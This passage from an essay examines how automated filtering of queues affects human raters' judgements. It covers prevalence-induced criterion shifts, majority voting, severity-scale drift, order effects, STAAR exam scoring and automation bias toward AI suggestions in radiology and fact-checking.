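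Both groups became stricter when they had feedback, though the professionals did so to a lesser degree. Neither group changed its criterion significantly without feedback. There was no sign of the low-prevalence effect and no clear concept change, only a slight drift toward one.

A stable criterion helps a manager who wants labels to keep one meaning, but it is less good for accuracy. On the researchers' scale, 0 is the midpoint between the two curves. At the professionals' d′ of roughly 1.6, the best criterion for 20% prevalence would be about 0.9. Without feedback, the professionals' average criteria at that prevalence were 0.51 and 0.31, depending on which condition they did first.

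A rater's criterion can also persist after the prevalence that produced it changes. Novices who finished the feedback condition at 20% prevalence then immediately classified cells without feedback at 50% prevalence. Their criterion averaged 0.83 over the first 60 cells of that block and 0.91 over the last 60, so they showed no sign of adjusting when blast cells became common again. Raters who learn a task with feedback and then move to a queue without it could likewise keep a criterion suited to the training set's prevalence. However, the block lasted only 120 trials, and nobody knows how long the effect would last.

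Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe explain that in many large hospitals an automated analyser examines blood samples first. The technologist then sees a set with a higher proportion of abnormal cells than the original samples, and passes a set with an even higher proportion to the pathologist. Both may know that disease is rarer among the patients than in the images they see, so it is unclear whether they judge by the prevalence among the patients or in the images.

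### Mammograms from an enriched list

A Swedish experiment tested radiologists on a set of mammograms similar to what an automated triage system might send them, though with far more cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms taken at Karolinska University Hospital between 2010 and 2013. Half came from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, and half from women who stayed healthy.

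In the original screening, two radiologists had read each examination, and if either flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. For the experiment, three radiologists followed the same procedure without being told how many of the women had cancer. They read all the images first unaided and then, at least six weeks later, with software that marked suspicious areas and scored each one from 0 to 100. The results below are from after the discussion step.

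| | Cancers recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment, unaided | 307 | 124 | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment, with software | 284 | 53 | 75% | 86% |

The unaided readers caught 75 more cancers than the original readers and recalled 118 more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the unaided readers gradually realised that cancer was common in the list and unintentionally began to require less evidence.

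A lower criterion probably explains only part of the change. The usual formula, applied to the team results, gives a d′ of about 2.4 in the original screening and 1.3 in the experiment. If the team had only lowered its criterion, it could have reached 81% sensitivity with a specificity of about 94%, compared with the 67% observed. The formula assumes two equal curves, which may exaggerate the gap, but the experimental readers also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

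The two groups of readers differed in more than the share of cancers they saw. The original radiologists knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms the woman had reported. The experimental readers knew neither, and had no earlier mammograms to show whether a suspicious patch was new. Because the two groups were different people, some of the gap may also reflect individual habits. The experimental readers' decisions affected no patients, whereas an unnecessary recall in real screening frightens a healthy woman and takes up clinic time. Two of the three experimental readers, Al-Bazzaz and Janicijevic, co-wrote the study and might have expected many cancers before they saw the first image.

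With the software, the readers' sensitivity fell and their specificity rose, bringing both closer to the software's own 69% and 96%. The software's threshold came from an earlier study rather than this list, and it matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. Seeing the output therefore moved the readers back towards the threshold they would have used on an ordinary list.

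When readers used the software, nearly all the readings they changed went from positive to negative. In the first-reader role, which two radiologists shared, 66 of 321 positive readings became negative and two negative readings became positive. The second reader changed 102 of 251 positives to negative and four negatives to positive. Many of the changes to negative were correct, but 25 in the first-reader role and 32 by the second reader were for women who had cancer. After discussion, the team missed 39 cancers that it had caught unaided and caught 16 that it had missed unaided, a net loss of 23.

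Readers kept their original judgement more often when an image had several signs of cancer or when they had been more confident in that judgement. They changed their minds more often about subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue. On average, reading an examination twice took 13 seconds, down from 21. Because the session with software always came second, some of the extra speed and caution may have come from practice or knowing what kind of list to expect.

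### What raters believe about the queue

The Karolinska result is hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback alone determines which way the threshold moves. The study describes no feedback on individual decisions, and nobody told the readers the prevalence. The coloured-dot results suggest that a jump from less than 1% cancer in daily work to 50% in the study should have made the readers less willing to recall patients, or at least left their threshold unchanged, but they became much more willing.

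*Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2019) reports experiments that varied the share of blast cells among images of blood cells. In one, 57 students classified cells when 50% were blasts and then when either 10% or 90% were. Another 39 students saw blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts, and 19 laboratory professionals moved from 50% to 90%. Participants had no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told the students at the start of each block what share of the cells would be blasts. The students missed more blasts when these were rare and raised more false alarms when they were common. False alarms also rose among the professionals, whose experiment left out the easy images of normal cells, much as a filter would.

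The table sets these results side by side.

| Experiment | Feedback on each case | What raters were told about prevalence | Readiness to say "yes" when positives were rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levari and colleagues, dots | No | It might fall, or would fall | Higher |
| Lyu and colleagues, dots | Yes | It might vary | Lower |
| Lyu and colleagues, dots | No | It might vary | Higher |
| Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, cells | Yes | Nothing | Lower |
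| Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, cells | No | Nothing | About the same |
| Trueblood, cells (students) | No | The exact share | Lower |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, mammograms | None described | Nothing | Lower |

Feedback may work mainly by teaching people how common positives are. If so, someone who already knows, because a researcher has told them or they can see it for themselves, wouldn't need it. Experienced radiologists are sure about many of the cancers they see. After twenty examinations with nine or ten obvious tumours, they would have a fair idea of how common cancers were in that list. A person judging bluish-purple dots has no such obvious cases from which to estimate the rate.

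In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, a cue that the next cell was more likely to be a blast was enough to bias both novices and pathologists slightly towards that answer before they saw the image.

People whom Levari and colleagues warned that blue dots would "definitely decrease" still widened their idea of blue, so belief doesn't fully explain the shift. They knew the direction of the change but not its size, and they had no right answer to discover, because where blue begins is a matter of personal judgment. Someone else can check a judgment about a cell or a tumour. If that difference matters, raters who label the severity of insults could behave more like the people judging dots, and radiologists more like those judging cells. No experiment has compared the two kinds of task on a real filtered queue.

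Prevalence may also affect novices and experts differently. Trueblood and her colleagues modelled each decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches one of two limits, "blast" or "non-blast". In this model, a rater can start closer to one limit before seeing the image, or can take the same image as stronger evidence for one answer. *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021) reports that students mostly showed the first bias and professionals the second. An ordinary criterion measure cannot distinguish the two. An expert whose threshold has moved may honestly report that the image looks more abnormal, and might find the bias hard to correct because it feels like part of what they see.

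### Why a majority vote may not help

Organisations often ask several raters to label each case and keep the most common answer. This removes mistakes that differ from person to person. But prevalence shifts the thresholds of everyone who shares a queue in the same direction, so extra votes can make the result worse.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed the students' answers from the blood-cell experiments. For each image they drew seven answers at random and took the majority, repeating this 100 times. Voting reduced both misses and false alarms in most conditions. But when only 10% of cells were blasts, individual students missed an average of 51.1% of them, and the miss rate rose with each step from one vote to three, five and seven. When 90% were blasts, the false alarm rate rose in the same way.

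The arithmetic is simple if every rater has the same chance, *q*, of recognising a positive and they make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right with probability

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*),

which is lower than *q* whenever *q* is below one half. With seven raters who each miss 30% of positives, the majority misses about 13%. If each misses 60%, the majority misses about 71%.

Even careful raters can end up on the wrong side of this line. The error-minimising rater with a d′ of 2 misses 68% of violations at 5% prevalence. Seven such raters, each with independent evidence, would miss about 85% of them by majority vote. Out of 1,000 posts, one rater would make about 40 mistakes and the panel about 42, because the extra misses outweigh the false alarms that voting removes. Each rater has chosen the best criterion for deciding alone, but the organisation then combines their decisions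 by majority vote, which further raises the evidence needed to call a post a violation.

Even when the average miss rate is below 50%, voting can make some labels worse. It improves the labels on obvious positives but worsens them on positives that nearly everyone misses. A human queue contains few obvious cases, so it may hold many positives that most raters would miss, even when the team's average miss rate looks acceptable. Epping and colleagues then tested, in a field experiment, whether changing the mix of known items could lower individual miss rates.

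The Swedish rule for combining opinions avoids this problem, because a cancer that only one of the two readers flags still goes to discussion.

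## How standards drift when clear cases disappear

A filter can change how severe a post seems to annotators even if the share of violations in their queue stays the same. If software clears the most harmless posts and deletes the most vicious ones, annotators see only the middle of the range. After months of this, they may start to treat the worst of these posts as extreme and the mildest as trivial, even though the written rules haven't changed.

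### Range and rank

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people judge an item by comparing it with the others in its set, and that they do this in two ways at once. They consider where it lies between the lowest and highest items, and they consider how many items rank below it. His range-frequency theory treats the final judgement as a compromise. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a study of satisfaction with payments, gives the theory in this form:

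*J* = *w* × *R* + (1 − *w*) × *F*.

*J* is the judgement of an item, on a scale from 0 to 1. *R* is the item's distance above the lowest item, as a fraction of the distance from the lowest to the highest. *F* is the item's rank, which in a large set is close to the share of items below it. The weight *w* runs from 0, where only the rank counts, to 1, where only the range does. Researchers have found support for the theory in judgements of wages, tips and the sweetness of drinks.

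The theory applies even when people can measure what they are judging. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* gives the example of students waiting for feedback on their work. A student can count the days, but whether the wait seems acceptable depends on the other waits they compare it with.

Judgements can depend on the spread of the cases people see as well as the average. In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, people judged how common one kind of item was in a display. They gave higher estimates when the proportions in the set were lower on average, a contrast effect. When the set contained more extreme proportions, their estimates also shifted to spread more evenly over the scale. A filter that trims both ends of a queue might therefore change how raters use a scale even if the average case stays the same.

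### A severity scale without its ends

Suppose a platform asks raters to score posts from 1 (trivial) to 7 (extreme), and every post has a true harm level between 0 and 100. In a stream of 1,000 posts, 700 have a harm level below 30, 200 are between 30 and 70, and 100 are above 70. Within the middle group, 80 posts are milder than a post at 40, 120 are milder than one at 50, and 160 are milder than one at 60.

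This example weights range and rank equally (*w* = 0.5) and calculates a rater's score as 1 + 6*J*. In the full stream, the post with a harm of 40 has an *R* of 0.40 and an *F* of 0.78, because 780 of the 1,000 posts are milder. Its *J* is 0.59 and its score is about 4.5. If the filter removes both ends, the harms in the queue run from 30 to 70. The post then has an *R* of 0.25 and an *F* of 0.40, and its score drops to about 3.0. The table gives the scores for all three posts.

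| Posts the rater sees | Harm of 40 | Harm of 50 | Harm of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| All but the 700 mildest | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| All but the 100 worst | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Only the middle 200 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

If the platform deletes anything that scores 4 or more, a rater who sees the whole stream deletes all three posts. A rater whose queue lacks the mildest posts deletes none of them, because they are now among the mildest in the set. Removing only the worst posts raises every score. When the filter removes both the mildest and the worst posts, the lowest of the three scores falls by about a point and a half, the highest rises slightly, and the gap between them roughly triples.

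The sizes of the shifts depend on the invented numbers and on the weight given to the range. If only the range counted, the post with a harm of 50 would score 4.0 in both the full stream and the middle group. The example also assumes that raters compare each post only with others in the current queue, not with posts they remember from earlier.

People may hold on to the scale they started with. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, asked 27 people to sort whole numbers into five ordered bins, one number at a time. Each person sorted nine sets of 30 numbers without knowing in advance how large the numbers would be. Another 26 people did the same with segments of a circle. After five numbers, people already used the bins differently for sets with different distributions, and the pattern often persisted to the end. The correlation between how many items a person had put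 in a bin after five trials and after thirty ranged from 0.38 to 0.62 for numbers and from 0.62 to 0.76 for circle segments.

That correlation is partly arithmetic, because the total after thirty trials includes the first five. The screen also showed each bin's running average, which moderators don't have. Still, simulations in the same paper suggest that a few cases are enough to build a scale. One simple method, which spaced five categories evenly between the highest and lowest values seen so far, worked nearly as well after ten cases as after twenty.

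If early cases do fix the scale, a rater who learned the job on the whole stream might keep the old standard for a while, but a new colleague who started on the filtered queue would build a scale from the middle cases alone. Staff turnover could then make the team's labels drift even if no individual rater's standard changed. A twenty-minute sorting task is too short to show how long an old standard would last.

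Real severity labels suggest that the worst comments make good reference points. In the Instagram data from Bisharat and colleagues, at least four of the five workers chose the same level for 45% of the comments whose most common label was "severe", compared with 28% for "moderate" and 22% for "mild". Only 487 of the 9,553 comments were severe, and a filter that deleted blatant abuse could remove many of them. The workers disagreed about most comments even though they had a written guide with examples, so a guide may not fully replace the clear cases that a filter removes.

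### The pull of the previous case

The case a rater has just seen can push the next judgement either way. In a contrast effect, a mild insult looks milder after a death threat. In assimilation, the rater starts from the previous score and doesn't move far enough from it, so the insult gets a higher score than it otherwise would. One annotator who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described a contrast effect. After several highly subjective texts in a row, this annotator tended to score the next text as less subjective than they might have after more objective ones.

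Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for both effects in existing crowdsourced labels. They tried to predict each label from the item's trusted answer and the worker's previous label. If the previous label still improved the prediction, the order had probably influenced the worker.

In two tasks with only two possible answers, workers tended to switch from their previous answer. One task was to decide which of two events happened first, and the other was to decide whether one sentence followed from another. For workers with at least 60% accuracy, the results imply that an item with a 50% chance of being labelled "true" after a "false" label would, after a "true" label, have a chance of about 36% in the first task and 46% in the second. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of the same answer to end.

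Ratings of machine translations moved the other way. Workers scored how much of the original meaning each translation kept, on a 100-point scale. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, on average, when it followed a highly rated one than when it followed a poorly rated one. Averaging the scores of fifteen workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the sentences in the same order. Among reliable workers, the effect was about a third as strong in the last third of a 100-sentence batch as in the first, which may be because they needed time to settle on a scale.

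When people rated the emotions in news headlines, the influence of one rating on the next disappeared once the researchers excluded workers whose scores matched the experts' poorly. Each worker rated six other things about a headline before rating the same emotion in the next one, which may have weakened any influence.

The previous case alone is unlikely to cause much drift. Among reliable workers, an increase of one standard deviation in the previous translation's score raised the next score by only about 0.03 standard deviations. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order so that this influence averages out. The range of cases in the whole queue probably matters more, and it is harder to correct for because shuffling a filtered queue doesn't restore the clear cases that every rater is missing.

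### From the first tweet to the fiftieth

A rater's standard can also shift within one sitting. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets by 908 people in the United States. Each person received a batch of 50 tweets in random order, so the later tweets should have been no milder than the earlier ones. But the fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

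Beck and colleagues suspect that tiredness or boredom caused the decline. They could not separate these from contrast or learning, because everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order, and they acknowledge that the random ordering may have failed. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of label and screen layout, and none of the ten showed a reliable increase in labels. The data cover only fifty posts, so they don't show whether the trend would continue over a full shift of several hundred.

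The layout of the questions can affect labels more than fifty tweets do. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when they were first asked whether the tweet was offensive. If a platform redesigned its review screen when it installed a filter, the new layout alone could change the share of items given a label by several percentage points.

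### Drift among essay markers

Exams provide the longest record of changing standards. A marker who becomes harsher over time gives later students lower scores for the same work. Researchers call this change in harshness rater severity drift. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, notes that a marker's severity tends to be related to their severity just before, which fits gradual change better than random jumps.

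The total effect of drift on exam results can be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research on a testing programme over several rounds of exams. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, while markers became slightly harsher on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes shifted a student's result by less than one point, according to the study's estimate, on tests whose scales covered 432 to 582 points.

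Measurement Incorporated is a scoring company and has an interest in showing that its field produces stable scores. The small total could also hide larger shifts, because a student's result combines many answers and harshness on one trait can cancel leniency on another. A moderation decision may depend on one person's label for one post, with no other labels to offset an error.

Experience may not protect a marker from drift. In a 2011 study of the marking of an English essay from England's national tests, Leckie and Baird found that new markers, experienced markers and team leaders were similarly accurate overall, and that their accuracy changed in similar ways over time. Individual markers' accuracy still varied significantly from one time to another.

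### Texas exams and the answers software finds hard

The marking system for STAAR, Texas's state school tests, closely resembles a human queue. Since December 2023, an automated engine has scored written answers, and people have scored about a quarter of them (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). A state official said that marking everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and take four to five times as many people.

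The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers from that spring's reading and language tests. Human markers scored 28.2% of them. They received the answers for which the automated scoring engine's confidence was lowest, a random sample of about 10% of all answers, and some answers with unusual features, such as many unrecognised words. The markers never saw the engine's score, so they could not follow it.

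To check consistency, the agency had a second person score some of the short answers and all of the essays. The table shows how often, on average, both people gave exactly the same score. Essays receive separate scores for ideas and for writing conventions, and the table averages the agreement rates for the two.

| Type of answer | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a sentence (0 or 1 point) | 94% | 88% |
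| Short answer about a passage (0 to 2 points) | 76% | 69% |
| Essay | 67% | 55% |

People agreed with each other less on answers the engine scored with low confidence, and the drop was largest for essays. The engine's agreement with human scores fell further. Across both kinds of short answer, it fell from 87.1% in the random sample to 72.5% in the low-confidence group, while agreement between two people fell from 84.8% to 78.9%.

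The low-confidence essays also covered less of the scale. Human scores for ideas run from 0 to 6, and their standard deviation averaged 1.98 in the random sample and 1.56 in the low-confidence group. The filter had left fewer of the best and worst essays, and range-frequency theory predicts that markers will then begin to spread the remaining essays across more of the scale.

However, the Texas markers still saw some clear cases that the engine could have scored by itself, as well as answers from the middle. Expert markers scored the unusual answers, and the other markers scored the low-confidence group and the random sample. The random sample made up more than a third of the other markers' work, and it works like an audit sample mixed into the human queue.

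None of these figures measures drift. The tests ran for less than two weeks, and the agency reported how often pairs of people agreed, not how each person's scores changed. Two markers who both became harsher would still agree with each other. Comparing people with the engine might not reveal the change either, because the agency retrained the engine on people's scores for answers from the same tests. If the markers had become harsher by then, the engine would have learned the harsher standard.

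Appeals are weak evidence of the markers' accuracy. Schools asked for 64,489 reading answers to be rescored in spring 2026, up from 21,620 the year before. People did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores. Menchaca reports that a person had given the original score for 42% of the answers whose scores were raised, although people normally score only about a quarter of all answers. The markers' standards could have slipped, but the markers also get the hardest answers, so more of their scores would be overturned even if their standards had not changed. Schools also choose which scores to challenge, and the published figures do not show how many of the challenged answers a person had originally scored.

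### Moderators and severe material

Moderators' queues are changing faster than exam markers', as platforms automate more decisions and leave people with the severe and ambiguous posts. Some moderators may prefer this. Bisharat and colleagues cite earlier research in which moderators were willing to delegate some work to software but wanted to keep the uncertain cases.

Concentrated exposure to severe material can harm the people who review it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit over psychological harm to its moderators, including post-traumatic stress disorder. The settlement concerned their health, not the accuracy of their decisions. A moderator's health may not indicate whether their standards have drifted.

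Severe material could make moderators more lenient or stricter. A moderator who has become used to threats may score them as less serious, and a mild insult would look milder by contrast after an hour of graphic violence. But distress could lead a moderator to delete a post quickly to avoid looking at it closely, and tiredness could lead to hasty decisions either to delete or to keep a post. The type of rule probably matters too. A moderator can apply a ban on a particular symbol without any emotional reaction to it, but deciding whether an insult is "moderate" or "severe" leaves much more room for a standard to shift.

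No published study appears to have followed the same platform moderators for months to test whether they label equivalent posts differently as their queue becomes more severe. The closest measurements of labels come from Beck and colleagues, whose annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive. Each annotator labelled only fifty tweets, in batches no filter had sorted.

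## When raters defer to the machine's suggestion

Many raters, unlike the Texas exam markers, see the machine's suggested label beside each case and must accept or change it. This can save time, but a rater who accepts a wrong suggestion records the machine's mistake as a human label.

Raters can defer to the machine's suggestion out of complacency or automation bias. Suppose the software suggests "acceptable" for a post that contains a coded slur. A complacent moderator skims the post because the suggestions are usually right, and never notices the slur. A moderator with automation bias notices the slur, suspects that the post breaks the rules, and accepts the suggestion anyway. Both enter the same wrong label, but reading more slowly would help only the first moderator. The second needs a better sense of when to overrule the machine. Most experiments record only the final label, which makes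 complacency and automation bias hard to tell apart.

### Monitoring a machine that is usually right

In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured complacency with a simple flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and fixed faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the volunteers had to catch it. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for others.

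After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures. They caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the variable system caught about four-fifths. When volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the missed faults, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. They also argued that automation bias depends partly on attention, so it is less distinct from complacency than the example of the two moderators suggests.

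Alberdi et al. warned in 2009 that "complacency" can be too easy an explanation. They argued that many of these errors may come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, and that how much someone relies on a computer depends on the case, the person's skill and the tool's design. A radiologist who can't tell whether a shadow is cancer has a reason to give the software some weight, even after studying the image carefully.

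The flight experiments apply only loosely to a human queue. The volunteers could ignore the gauges for minutes at a time, but a moderator has to label every post and usually judges them one by one. The filter also handles the cases on which it is most reliable, so raters on the queue often see wrong suggestions. Both differences should make complacency less likely. But a moderator with a quota still has competing demands on their attention, because every extra minute on one post delays the next.

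Complacency may be a bigger risk for people who check an audit sample, which includes cases the filter settled. If they can see the machine's label, they will find it right nearly every time and may stop looking for errors.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each one, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

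| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of those mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

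Diagnostic Imaging noted that the experiment had no readings without AI. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to classify anyway, so the table can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that an experiment with a simulated system measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, which may differ from how they treat a tool they use every day.

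Of the last 40 suggestions, 30% were wrong, which would be a high error rate for software reading ordinary screening images. That rate is quite realistic for a human queue, which holds the cases the machine finds hardest. The ten correct suggestions at the start are less realistic, because they gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system that a filtered queue might never provide.

In a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the software had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very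 experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group seems to have had only three readers, so one unusually confident expert could have made a large difference.

Both studies suggest that experience at least partly protects people from deferring to the machine's bad suggestions. This matters when staffing a human queue, because a new rater who starts there sees the machine's worst suggestions before building any independent skill.

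Eye tracking can help separate complacency from automation bias. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. On those images, the readers also looked directly at the cancers less often and for less time. This seems more like complacency, because readers who saw the cancer and then deferred to the software would probably have looked at it longer.

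Trust can also raise a person's confidence without changing the label. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category, it was often because the output showed something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If residents become more confident without looking at the image again, their confidence may no longer match their accuracy.

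The Karolinska radiologists who withdrew positive readings after seeing the software's output may have been deferring to it as well as correcting their threshold.

### Labels that are already filled in

Data annotators often start with a form that the machine has already filled in. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A value "according to the AI" appeared above each table, and the annotator had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors.

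The researchers expected the first few suggestions to affect how annotators judged later ones. For half the annotators the first three suggested values were all correct, and for the other half all three were wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven, four of which were wrong. The result is mildly reassuring for raters who move from an ordinary stream to a filtered queue, since three good suggestions did not make annotators noticeably more trusting. But three may be too few to show the effect, since the flight volunteers took about 20 minutes to become complacent.

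Beck and colleagues also asked half the annotators to supply the right value whenever they rejected one. These annotators rejected fewer values, perhaps to avoid the extra work. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy did not differ between the two groups in a model that accounted for the annotators' backgrounds.

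That balance would depend on the queue. If nearly all the suggestions were wrong, the extra errors people let through would outnumber the correct values they left alone.

Whether annotators caught an error depended much more on its type. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. One value looked wrong but was correct under the rules, and only 21% of annotators recognised this. A good filter would probably handle the simple number checks and leave people with the questions about rules, where the annotators did worst.

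Annotators who liked AI and automation let more errors through than sceptics did. Fewer than half of the annotators answered the survey about their attitudes, and the rest behaved like those who favoured AI. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Annotators spent about as long on tables with correct values as on tables with wrong ones (55 and 54 seconds), so a manager could not have found the doubtful labels by looking for quick decisions.

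Suggestions can be more influential when the question has no single right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara tested LLM suggestions on subjective labelling tasks with 410 annotators. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and shifted the distribution of labels towards the LLM's answers. LLMs scored against these labels appeared more accurate than when they were scored against labels from unaided people. An organisation that checks its filter against labels from raters who saw the filter's suggestions could overestimate the filter's accuracy in the same way.

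Some information from the machine helps. In the street-scene study where unaided reviewers adjusted the wrong boxes, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues also tested a display that coloured each box on a scale from blue (certain) to red (uncertain). People who saw the colours concentrated on the uncertain boxes and left more of the good ones alone. On average, their boxes overlapped 89.0% with the correct ones, compared with 88.3% for people without colours and 86.9% for the model alone. They also took about two seconds less per image, although this difference was not significant in a stricter analysis.

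The gain came mostly from harder images. The colours showed people where to look but not where the edge of a car should be, which may be why they helped without encouraging deference.

### Why deference costs more on rejected cases

A suggestion is worth following if the machine is more likely to be right than the rater when the two disagree. Suppose each case has two possible labels. Write *a* for the machine's accuracy and *h* for the rater's unaided accuracy, and assume that they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the rater is right with probability

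*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)].

This is above one half whenever *h* is greater than *a*.

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right in 87.7% of all cases and an individual rater in 75.1%. By the formula, the rater would be right in about 30% of disagreements and should usually defer to the AI. On the cases the filter sent to people, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and an individual rater 67.3%, so the rater would be right in about 57% of disagreements and should usually keep their own answer.

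A rater who always deferred to the machine would raise their accuracy from 75.1% to 87.7% on the whole stream, but lower it from 67.3% to 60.5% on the queue. Deferring can therefore make sense before a filter is added and be a mistake afterwards. These figures assume that human and machine errors are independent, which is too simple, because people and machines often get the same cases wrong. A good rater would also decide case by case, deferring more readily when unsure.

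### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

Jain and colleagues tested how raters behave on such a queue. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate. The researchers trained another model to check the same sentences. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence, selects quotations, explains what they imply, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of remaining runs that agreed with it became its confidence.

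People judged the 280 sentences on which no more than 62% of these runs agreed. Several people voted on each sentence, and their combined votes were right 71.3% of the time. Using the AI's answers for all the other sentences gave 89.3% accuracy on the whole set, up from 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences.

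They then recruited ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, and gave nine of them different kinds of help. The table shows individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
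| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but did worse than chance when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score to the same display did not prevent this, and neither did warnings in several places that the information could be misleading.

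The quotations gave raters evidence but left them to draw the conclusion. Only the quotation group was reliably more accurate overall than unaided raters. Its lead over the group that saw reasoning and verdicts could be due to chance, so the study is stronger evidence that quotations help than that they work better than every other display.

Jain and colleagues attribute the drop in raters' accuracy on sentences the AI misjudged to over-reliance. But anyone who gives a fallible suggestion any weight will do worse when it is wrong, even if they weigh it perfectly. A better test is whether the losses outweigh the gains. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points on the sentences it had judged correctly and lowered it by about 16 on the others. Because the AI was right slightly more often than wrong, raters' overall accuracy rose by 2.5 points, which could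 be due to chance.

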